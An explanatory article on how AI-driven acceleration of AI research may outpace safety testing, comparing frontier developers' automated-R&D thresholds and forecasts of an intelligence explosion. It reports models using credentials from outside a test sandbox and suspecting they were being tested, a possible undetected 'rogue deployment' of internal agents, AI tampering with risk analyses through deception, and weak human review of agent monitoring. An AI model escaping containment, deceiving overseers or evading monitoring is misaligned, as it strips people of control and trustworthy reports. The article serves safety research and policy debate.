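# Faster AI research and the time left to test each new model

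## How AI models are tested for danger, and why AI research has a threshold of its own

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capabilities are at or near the highest available when it is built. A few companies build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Before releasing a new one, they usually test whether it could do serious harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Many also publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which capabilities call for which precautions. Several of these frameworks cover skill at AI research, even though it harms nobody by itself. Companies already use their models to help build the next ones, and if that speeds up development enough, new models may arrive before anyone has properly tested the previous ones and before governments have written rules for them.

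In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the AI research threshold in its own framework. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's grounds, which were "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than anything it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the safety document for its newest model that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold.

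### From training run to release

Development begins with pretraining. The developer runs a very large amount of text and other data through the model and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, until it predicts the next fragment of text well. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks with checkable answers, such as programming problems with automated tests, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Both stages take a lot of computation, so a good part of AI research aims at algorithmic progress, which means finding better methods that get the same capability from less computation.

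AI companies often give a new model to their own staff first, which is called internal deployment. In *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) found that researchers often use new models to advance their own work before the public can use them. Some models are never released outside the company.

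A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could do serious harm or help someone else do it. One common design measures uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with AI than without it. Testers give novices a task related to weapons, let some of them use the model, and compare the results. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with uplift trials, a check on whether the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and a public benchmark of biology questions, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that designs such tests. A test that draws out only part of a model's capability understates the danger, so seven of the twelve companies whose policies METR compared commit to drawing out the full capability when they evaluate a model.

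Developers test how a model behaves as well as what it can do. Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain the model. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The improvement is hard to interpret because Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was in a test, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

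Most frameworks place the tests during training, before deployment and again after it. A test just before public release comes late if staff have already been using the model for weeks, and some testing now happens earlier. In February 2026 Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview before letting employees use it, which it had not done for any earlier model. That spring outside assessors also gained access to models at this stage. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge.

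Developers report the results in two kinds of document. A system card covers one model and usually appears with its release. A risk report comes out periodically and covers the risk from all of a developer's models together, which can include unreleased ones. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August covers both the public Mythos 5 and an internal system called "Model 2".

### If-then commitments

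The idea behind safety frameworks dates from early 2023, when METR, with advisers including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, worked out what it wanted to ask of AI companies. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), a talk by METR's policy director, explains that METR wanted each company to name the specific capabilities it would today consider itself unprepared to handle safely if it saw them in its models. The company turns its answer into conditional promises. If a test shows capability X, precaution Y must be in place, and if Y is not ready, the company stops until it is.

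Painter's standard example is a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The developer of such a model needs strong assurance that it refuses these requests from ordinary users. The developer also needs security good enough to stop anyone from stealing the weights, because a thief could retrain the model to stop refusing.

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to write one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, four more joined later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies. Nine of them contain capability thresholds and eight contain conditions for halting development. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before deployment for models at its High level, and during development for models at its Critical level. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, giving less weight to yes-or-no thresholds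 and more to an overall judgement of risk. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework with thresholds and comply with it.

The precautions can be ordinary. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.2, which is open to everyone, has filters that block high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply to use it. In its September 2026 system card for the previous pair of models, Anthropic treated the lower of its two chemical and biological thresholds as reached, but not the higher one, which concerns novel weapons.

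Painter argues that the design lets people who disagree about the future sign the same document. Someone who thinks dangerous capabilities are decades away or nonsense loses nothing by agreeing to act if they appear. He also reports that company managers put more people into security and safety once they see that missing precautions could delay the next model.

A developer whose model has not crossed a threshold is in effect arguing that the model cannot do the dangerous thing, and that argument holds only while there are tasks the model fails. Painter describes RE-Bench, for which METR spent months building AI research tasks that would take researchers from top laboratories about eight hours. In early 2025, language models already did about as well on these tasks as the humans did in their first two hours.

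### What AI research consists of

Toner and colleagues divide AI research between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide how to use the available computation. Research engineers write the code, monitor runs, fix bugs, improve efficiency and build datasets and training environments. A laboratory also has other work to do, from raising money to running data centres.

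AI has advanced much further in engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Code per engineer rose eightfold, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Claude is also strong at running an experiment once a person has set the goal. One recurring test asks it to speed up code that trains a small model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

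People still mostly choose what to work on. In one Anthropic project, Claude agents worked on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores, against 23% for two human researchers working for about a week. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. In another Anthropic study, Mythos Preview proposed a better next step 64% of the time when a researcher had made a wrong choice. When the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time, so the 64% is mostly evidence that Claude can catch some human mistakes. A Claude model did the judging in both cases.

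The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement and each generation speeds up the next. Anthropic said in June that it had not reached this point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

### Why research ability counts as a danger

Skill at AI research is dangerous indirectly, because it can bring models to the other danger thresholds sooner. Suppose that tests this month show a model falling well short of helping with a biological weapon. The developer relies on that margin until it tests again, and how long the margin lasts depends on how fast capability is growing. If the rate of growth doubles, the margin lasts half as long. Painter argues that if AI takes over the research altogether, nobody can confidently put an upper bound on what the systems will be able to do, and it becomes hard to rule out any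 of the other dangers. In that case, he thinks a company might need security that can hold off a state, or arguments about control and alignment that may not yet be technically possible. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the rate of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase.

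Toner and colleagues are also concerned that as AI does more of the research, people read and understand less of it, while competition pushes companies to hand even more of the work to AI. A model with unwanted goals could then shape its successors.

However, some participants in the Georgetown workshop saw AI research tools as an ordinary advance in software, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Others questioned whether skill at AI research carries over to other fields at all, and the workshop did not settle the matter. A system could be very good at improving AI and still need large amounts of real-world data, or slow trial and error in a laboratory, before it was useful in biology. If so, faster AI research would bring the other dangers forward by less, and with some delay.

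Six of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison list AI research or self-improvement as a risk: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. The wording of the thresholds differs and has changed over time. At least in Anthropic's case, they are deliberately set well short of catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but still considered it plausible that those models had crossed an "early warning threshold".

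### Three clocks

Claims that AI is "speeding up" can mean that public releases are closer together, that a company is developing new generations of models faster internally, or that capability is growing faster. Often one of these changes without the others.

Public releases are the easiest to follow. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. It released their successors on November 9, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). But a release is partly a commercial decision, and may bring lower prices or looser filters with only a modest gain in ability. A model generation is a new model clearly more capable than its developer's last one, whether or not anyone outside uses it.

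METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic systems whose training finished in July, August–September and September–October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The public Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the middle one, Model 3, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, so Model 4 already existed by the time customers received Mythos 5.2.

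Researchers measure the growth of capability with a capability index, a single score per model that combines many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index or Anthropic's own version of it. Dividing the current rate of progress by the rate in an earlier period gives a speed-up factor, where 2x means that two years of earlier progress now take one. METR put Anthropic's speed-up factor at about 1.9x relative to the period before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees told METR that their uplift from the best internal model averaged around 12 times their normal productivity. A whole company speeds up less than its employees feel they do, partly because some steps, such as human review of code, have not sped up with the rest.

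Release frequency and capability growth can change independently. Suppose a company's models gain 12 points a year on some index, and it moves from two releases a year to four while capability grows at the same rate. Each release then brings 3 points instead of 6, and the gap between releases halves, so testers have less time per model. If the company instead keeps to two releases a year while growth doubles, each new model is 12 points ahead of the last, a full year of progress at the old rate. Old test results then go out of date sooner, even though the release schedule hasn't changed.

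An index has the drawback of being a lagging indicator. It shows a change only after it has happened, because someone must build the models before anyone can score them. Toner and colleagues class tests of research skills as leading indicators, which show a change earlier, reasoning that a model has an ability before people make much use of it. The distinction also helps explain Anthropic's two statements in November, since the system card concerned one finished model and the prospectus concerned where the company expected its research to go.

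Outsiders can follow only the public releases, which may give a misleading picture. Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support an argument for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise steady pace, but that this argument fails once the internal models are included. The data on those internal models are public because Anthropic let METR see them, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Toner and colleagues would like developers to disclose the gap between their internal and public models, among other figures.

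## The case that new models will outrun testing

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and makes a podcast about large-scale risks, set out most of the case that new models will outrun testing in an episode on METR's review of Anthropic. In full it goes like this:

1. AI systems do a growing share of AI research, so a company finishes its next model sooner.
2. The next model is better at research and does more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still.
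3. Some steps in testing and in government take a fixed amount of calendar time, however fast the research goes.
4. So each round leaves less time to check a model before it starts helping to build its successor, and more capability builds up that nobody has tested.

80,000 Hours assumes the fixed delays exist, but other writers give examples. Anthropic points out in its June essay that greater intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or make a constitutionally scheduled election happen sooner. The slow steps in testing include trials with human volunteers.

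### How much progress fits inside one test

Multiplying the speed-up factor by the length of a test gives the progress made while the test runs, in weeks at the old rate. The table below does this for an imaginary developer that used to produce a new model generation every six months and whose tests take ten weeks. All the figures are illustrative.

| Speed-up factor | Old-rate progress during a ten-week test | Time between generations | Generations per test |
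|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 10 weeks | 26 weeks | 0.4 |
| 2x | 20 weeks | 13 weeks | 0.8 |
| 5x | 50 weeks | about 5 weeks | about 2 |
| 10x | 100 weeks | under 3 weeks | about 4 |

At a 5x speed-up, the developer finishes about two more generations before it has the test results for the first. At 2x, the test ends only three weeks before the next generation arrives. The next generation arrives just as the test ends when the speed-up equals the old gap between generations divided by the length of the test, which is 26 weeks divided by 10 weeks, or 2.6x. If the tests took three weeks, the developer could speed up almost ninefold before a new generation arrived during testing.

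The length of the test therefore matters as much as the speed-up, and real durations vary a lot. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic, although it was studying the company's research speed and not testing one model for dangers. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview before internal use took 24 hours. Even at a 5x speed-up, only five days' worth of progress at the old rate would happen in that time.

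### Why the pace might keep rising

The table assumes that the speed of AI research stays constant while a test runs, but in the argument it rises. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of why it might rise. The paper appeared on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

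They use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They focus on software (better algorithms, data and code) because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while better chips depend on years of manufacturing and construction. Two of them, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, had already warned in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that software progress alone could outpace society's ability to adapt.

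The feedback comes from the effective research workforce, which grows as AI systems improve. Chan and colleagues estimate its size from the roughly 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, that OpenAI can generate in a day. They count 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day because models working on METR's RE-Bench tasks produced about that many in runs of up to eight hours. This gives about 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way, compared with the few thousand people who do this work at the leading companies now. The estimate assumes that a model as good as a human expert would cost about as much to run as today's models do.

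A bigger workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress, because good ideas get harder to find as a field matures. Economists who study innovation measure this with the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software means a proportionally larger workforce. If *r* is above 1, each round of improvement then leads to a bigger one, and progress accelerates. If *r* is exactly 1, the pace stays the same, and if it is below 1, progress slows.

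Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on three areas of AI research and arrived at central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If *A* is the quality of the software, its growth rate after full automation is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{\lambda-\beta}$$

where *c* is a constant, λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find (*r* is λ divided by β). The averages across the three areas are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which leaves an exponent of 0.39. Each doubling of *A* then raises the growth rate by about 31%, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, going by recent estimates of how fast software improvements reduce the computation needed for training. After about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth takes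 five weeks.

Chan and colleagues don't apply the equation to testing, but doing so shows how a rising pace changes the table. With these numbers, the pace reaches 2x after about nine and a half months and 5x after about fifteen. A ten-week test that starts at the 5x point covers about 77 weeks of old-rate progress, instead of the 50 it would cover at a constant 5x, because development keeps accelerating during the test. A ten-week test that starts at the 10x point can't finish in time, since the equation gives infinite progress about eight weeks after that point. Chan and colleagues say this can't happen in reality, because researchers must solve some problems one after another and hardware speed is limited. The equation must therefore become inaccurate at some unknown point.

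The value of *r* is also uncertain. The 90% credible intervals for the three areas run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so the data for the first two are compatible with progress that fades. Ho and Whitfill's data come from years when companies were rapidly adding computing power. Some of the progress that seems to come from better ideas may have come from more chips, in which case the true *r* is lower. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after pretraining, and including them would raise *r*.

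Diminishing returns are one of four frictions that Chan and colleagues consider. Another is the supply of computing power and data. The little evidence available suggests that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computation as the largest models grow, but they say it is unclear whether experiments do. A third is tasks that are hard to automate, and they have no data on how much these would slow progress. The fourth is that some processes take time, mainly training runs, which can last three months or more. To produce a new generation every five weeks, as in the table, a company would have to overlap its runs, shorten them, or keep improving one model through further training. Chan and colleagues think there is a coherent path to an explosion despite these frictions, but that productivity gains so far are below the level needed to start one.

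### How the versions differ

Chan and colleagues worry mostly that governments and society will run out of time, and they give no estimate of how long tests take. They expect some fields to suffer more than others. In computer security, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one recipient at a time. A model that can help with biological weapons might also arrive before the safeguards against its misuse are ready.

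In Anthropic's essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark make a case that rests on weaker assumptions about what AI can do. They argue that progress would accelerate even if Claude never learned to choose good research questions. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at that. If people spend their time setting the direction, which is only a few percent of the work, each of them can steer far more research.

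Favaro and Clark call the result "compounding acceleration", but their own reasoning implies a limit. They cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. If people keep 5% of the work and take as long over it as before, total speed can't rise more than 20-fold, even if AI does the rest instantly. Only full recursive self-improvement removes that limit. Of the three futures the essay considers, Favaro and Clark think the most likely is one in which AI development becomes largely automated but people still set directions and judge results. They think a stall, which would give society the most time, is unlikely.

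Anthropic has begun to automate code review, one of its slow human steps. A Claude model now checks every proposed change before it goes into the codebase. Anthropic ran this reviewer over old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expect companies to go much further in replacing human work with AI, including in the slow steps. Suppose a job takes nine days of research and one day of human review. Skipping the review saves a tenth of the time. If AI cuts the research to one day, skipping the review saves half. The more of the work AI does, the more a company gains by handing over whatever people still do, and competition adds to the temptation.

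In this version testing may well keep up with development, but AI agents do the checking. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's figures that its monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week and that people read about 50 of them, or at most 0.0001% of all activity. Software picks out those 50 as the most suspicious, so the percentage overstates the problem, but people still depend on the software to pick the right ones. More time wouldn't fix every test either. Pistillo and colleagues mention a recent case in which standard alignment evaluations could not tell ordinary production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned.

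The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has estimated when AI research might accelerate. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which coding agents speed up AI research and set off an intelligence explosion in 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median estimates were later. Kokotajlo's own median had moved to 2028 before publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the co-authors. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a December update, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had, largely because the group now expected less speed-up from AI before full automation.

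METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic reversed this. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that the AI-driven part of the acceleration is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" some time in 2027. This is, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

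Within a year the group moved its forecasts by years in one direction and then back, both times largely because it revised its estimate of the speed-up from partial automation. The latest change depends on one company's data, most of which is not public. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that many premises remain hotly contested, and that most people in the field who fear extreme outcomes still expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

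80,000 Hours extrapolates furthest from METR's result, warning in the episode that if the speed-up keeps climbing, two years of progress could take six months, then three months, then six weeks. At six weeks, progress would be about 17 times faster, and a ten-week test would cover more than three years of progress at the old rate. That sequence depends on the feedback staying strong.

### What the argument depends on

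The case depends on AI speeding up research as a whole, not just the parts that are easy to measure. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that it does so as much as forecasters suppose. He compares forecasts with OpenAI's data on the work its own staff give to AI, and finds that between June and October 2026 the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* projected. This is evidence against the faster forecasts, but weaker evidence about METR's finding, because Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

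The argument also assumes that developers put models to work before they finish testing them, since untested capability can't build up otherwise. Suppose the imaginary developer in the table spends 16 weeks building each generation and 10 weeks testing it, and doesn't use a model until testing ends. If it builds five times faster, the cycle shrinks from 26 weeks to about 13, so the company only roughly doubles its speed. Even instant building would leave a ten-week cycle, with every generation tested before use.

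Developers have a strong reason not to wait for testing, and it gets stronger as research speeds up. At five times the old rate, a ten-week wait means giving up almost a year of old-rate progress, and a rival that isn't waiting may pull ahead. Anthropic says in its essay that it would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that a pause by one company would mainly change who is in front. Safety frameworks exist partly to make companies wait anyway, so how far testing falls behind depends a good deal on whether companies keep those commitments when waiting means giving up more progress.

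The extreme versions of this argument, in which the gaps between generations keep shrinking, rely on feedback from one generation to the next. A weaker conclusion holds without it. Suppose the speed-up settles at around METR's 2x, or at 1.4x, which 80,000 Hours reports as the philosopher Toby Ord's reading of the same test scores after allowing for a one-off jump from an unusually large training run. At 1.4x, the imaginary developer produces a generation about every 19 weeks, so a ten-week test finishes well before the next one. The test also finishes in time at 2x. But a company that used to retest every six months would have to retest about every four months at 1.4x, or every three at 2x, to keep its results equally fresh.

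Pistillo and colleagues' concern doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion either, since people can lose track of what AI agents are doing at any pace of progress if other agents do the checking. Governments have less time to spare than testers do. If a law takes two years to pass, the models it applies to would be ahead of the ones its drafters started with by as much progress as used to take 2.8 to 4 years.

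## The case that early thresholds leave time to act

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company added an AI research threshold in October 2024 because AI systems that advance AI development could bring rapid, unpredictable progress and outpace its ability to evaluate the risks. To set an early threshold like this, a developer chooses a sign that AI has begun to speed up research, one that should appear while people still run the research and can slow it down, and promises stronger precautions once it appears. This gives the developer time to act only if the sign comes well before AI replaces the researchers and the developer recognises it.

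### Why the trigger comes before full automation

The first frameworks focused on a different risk. Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 had a threshold for autonomous replication, which is a model's ability to copy itself across servers and earn the money to keep running. In 2024 Anthropic reduced this to a checkpoint that only prompts further tests, because it had decided that replication at the levels it first had in mind didn't call for stronger safeguards. Painter says that at METR he similarly came to see the automation of AI research as the more important turning point. He adds that companies rarely ask METR why they should test for it, because they find the danger intuitive.

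Anthropic's main reason for acting early, in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force from 8 July 2026, is that faster AI research would bring the other dangers sooner. Precautions against them take time to build. Painter mentions frontier companies with fewer than 30 employees, and recounts being told that such a company might have to stop all its research and put everyone on security to meet the requirements.

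Early thresholds also prompt testing while people still produce the results, which makes the results easier to trust. Anthropic warns that once AI research is largely automated, AI systems may do much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments, and may be good enough at deception to tamper with it. The company concludes that it needs stricter standards of evidence at that stage.

Anthropic also treats AI research as a warning sign for other fields. Its threshold nominally covers any field where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics and weapons development. For now the company tests only AI research, because current systems are probably strongest there and the field is easier to assess.

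Not every company worries about the same danger. Google DeepMind's framework, as METR quotes it, describes the risk as misuse of models that can accelerate AI progress, which could let people obtain or spread other powerful models unsafely. On that view, the risk depends on who gets hold of the model, so a developer could reduce it with good security even if its own research sped up.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy included an early trigger, a checkpoint below its two AI research thresholds. A model would reach the checkpoint when it could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. Until then, Anthropic considered both thresholds ruled out. The company aimed to have stronger security nearly ready by the time a model reached the checkpoint, and it would then publish an update and start testing for the thresholds. A company can meet such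 a trigger while its models are still fairly safe, as METR thought plausible of Anthropic's July models.

### The thresholds as written

The table gives each condition in close to the company's wording. Anthropic's dates are when each version took effect. The other entries follow the wording METR recorded in December 2025 for its comparison. A condition leads if it can be met before research speeds up, and lags if it can be met only afterwards.

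| Framework | Level | Condition | Kind | Leads or lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 31 March 2025 to 23 February 2026 | AI R&D-4 | Can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Worker replaced | Leads |
| Anthropic, same dates | AI R&D-5 | One year of growth in effective compute equals two average years from early 2018 to early 2024 (about 35² or roughly 1,000x), observed or projected | Rate | Lags if observed, leads if projected |
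| Anthropic, 8 July 2026 | Automated R&D, full substitution | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of 5 | Worker replaced | Leads |
| Anthropic, 8 July 2026 | Automated R&D, dramatic acceleration | Double the rate of progress, observed or expected, plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to accelerate further | Rate | Lags if observed, leads if expected |
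| OpenAI, version 2 | High | Same effect as giving every researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | Help to researchers | Leads |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Critical, leading indicator | A superhuman research-scientist agent | Worker replaced | Leads |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Critical, lagging indicator | A generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustainably for several months | Rate | Lags |
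| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has substantially accelerated AI progress from historical rates | Rate | Lags |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Automation level 1 | Can fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI, at about the same total cost | Worker replaced | Leads |
| Microsoft | High | Can do tasks worth several days of generalist human labour, or the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level | Share of work | Leads |
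| Microsoft | Critical | Can fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour | Worker replaced | Leads |
| Amazon | Critical | Can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks | Worker replaced | Leads |
| Magic | Illustrative level | Dramatic acceleration in effective compute, or effective replacement of high-level researchers | Rate or worker replaced | Either |

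Neither Meta nor xAI has a threshold for automated AI research. Meta treats it as an enabling capability that its evaluators must allow for when they judge how far a model could be improved in hacking or weapons. xAI's nearest equivalent is a loss-of-control threshold based on honesty, under which a model may be deployed if it lies in fewer than half the cases on a benchmark that pressures it to lie.

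Amazon's threshold, Microsoft's Critical level and Anthropic's substitution test all require AI to fully replace human researchers, so they are not early thresholds. The early ones are OpenAI's High level, Microsoft's High level, Anthropic's doubled rate and, depending on what "substantially" means, Google DeepMind's acceleration level. Anthropic's old AI R&D-4 threshold was also early, because a company that can automate an entry-level researcher still needs its senior ones.

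A developer would meet even the replacement tests at different times, because they allow different costs. Suppose an AI system could do everything a company's researchers do, but at three times the cost. It would meet Anthropic's substitution test but not Google DeepMind's, which requires comparable cost, or Microsoft's, which requires a fraction of the cost. If running costs then fell far enough, the same system would cross those two thresholds without becoming more capable.

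According to METR, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define, for each risk the code lists, at least one level that their model hasn't yet reached. One of these risks is loss of control, which covers models that improve themselves or build other models. A signatory that crosses an early threshold for this risk therefore needs another one above it.

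### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic has revised its AI research threshold several times. The October 2024 version had a single threshold, which the company split into AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 in March 2025.

AI R&D-5 was the most precise threshold anyone had written. A footnote in Anthropic's policy gives the calculation behind its 1,000x figure. The company assumed that the computation used to train frontier models had grown by 4.2x a year, that more efficient algorithms were worth another 2.8x, and that improvements after pretraining were worth another 3x. Multiplied together, these give about 35x a year. Two years of progress in one year is therefore 35 × 35, or about 1,200x, which Anthropic rounded down to 1,000x.

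The figure was less precise than it looked, because the 3x was an informal estimate and the calculation squares any error in it. Two average years would come to about 550x if improvements after pretraining were really 2x a year, and about 2,200x if they were 4x. The threshold also didn't depend on the cause of the speed-up, so a developer could in principle have met it by buying enormous numbers of chips, with no contribution from AI.

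On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it liked (Anthropic, 2026). It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its precautions wouldn't rest only on those judgements.

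Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole policy and dropped the entry-level researcher from the AI research threshold. AI R&D-4 had required an argument that a model with unwanted goals wouldn't do serious harm, and a separate threshold now calls for a similar argument about AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could plausibly sabotage its work. But Anthropic's measure of how far AI has taken over research no longer has a step below doubled progress. The company acknowledges in the July version that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding precautions.

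Version 3.0 described the remaining threshold as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the growth of AI capabilities overall. The productivity gains that Anthropic's employees reported to METR were several times the company's overall speed-up, so under the productivity reading Anthropic would have crossed its threshold long before.

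The July version also specified what to compare the current rate with. Progress must now be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Suppose a company's models used to gain 12 points a year on some index, but good ideas have since become so scarce that people alone would manage only 6. If the company still gains 12 with AI's help, AI has doubled the rate people would achieve alone, but progress is no faster than it used to be. The company would have to gain 24 points a year to meet the threshold.

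Anthropic reasons that a steady overall rate of progress gives little cause to expect an acceleration, because whatever slows human research may keep cancelling out the help from AI. This makes sense for testing time, since new models would arrive no faster than before. It fits the worry about control less well, because in the example half the progress depends on AI, and people may already understand less of the research than they used to.

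Both clarifications ruled out cases that a looser reading would have counted. Anthropic still declared the threshold met in November. The company acknowledged in July that a threshold meant to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement had "proven difficult to operationalize".

### Signs that lead and signs that lag

A test of whether AI can replace a worker can in principle give a result before anyone uses the model for that work. But the test is hard to run, and Anthropic began to have difficulty with its AI R&D-4 threshold as models failed fewer of the test tasks. Painter expects the same problem to arise for most dangers. For AI research, he suggests conditions based on how much a company uses its models.

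None of the frameworks in the table contains a threshold of that kind. Microsoft's High level, which refers to the "vast majority of coding tasks", comes closest, but it concerns what a model could do rather than what it does. A measured share of the work would be easier to check than whether a model could replace a researcher. It would also be easier to misread, because a company can have AI write nearly all its code while people still choose the research questions, and without its models improving much faster.

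Rates measure the outcome that matters, so they avoid the problem of imagining a replacement. But observing a doubling over a year takes about a year of data, and development may speed up a good deal in that time. This delay is why the words "observe or expect" matter so much in Anthropic's version. Zinner points out that a company that waits for benchmark scores to confirm the trend may decide on precautions too late for the research they should cover.

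Outsiders can't easily check a threshold that depends on what a company expects. The company can also forecast too little acceleration, and commercial pressure favours a low forecast because a high one brings precautions sooner. Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies only where use of a model has already sped up progress, so it avoids the drawbacks of forecasting but doesn't provide the extra time to act. It has no number attached, so the company could consider it met at 1.5x or at 4x.

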